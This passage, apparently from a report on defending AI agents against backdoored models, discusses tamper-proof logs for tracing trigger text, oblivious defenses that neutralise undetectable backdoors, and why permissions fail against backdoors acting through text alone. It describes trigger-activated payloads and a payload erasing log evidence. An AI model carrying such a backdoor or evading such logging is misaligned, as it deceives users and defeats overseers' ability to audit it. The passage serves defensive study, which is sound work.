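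Logs of commands, file changes and network connections help after a failure. If the payload runs, the log should contain both the command and the text before it, which probably includes the trigger. An auditor can then test that text on the suspect model and search other agents' logs for it. The agent must not be able to edit the log, or the payload could erase the evidence.

Sometimes a defender can neutralise a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that provably do this using only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work even on undetectable backdoors. The guarantees depend on mathematical properties of the correct answers. An agent's open-ended work has no obvious equivalent of these properties, because many different commands can be correct.

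Permissions and approvals do little against edits that cause harm through the model's text alone, because a model needs no access to any system to state a false fact or answer a dangerous request when it sees a trigger. The operator can check important facts against an independent source and screen answers for dangerous content with a separate model from a different supplier. However, someone who downloads the checkpoint and runs it privately can leave those checks out.
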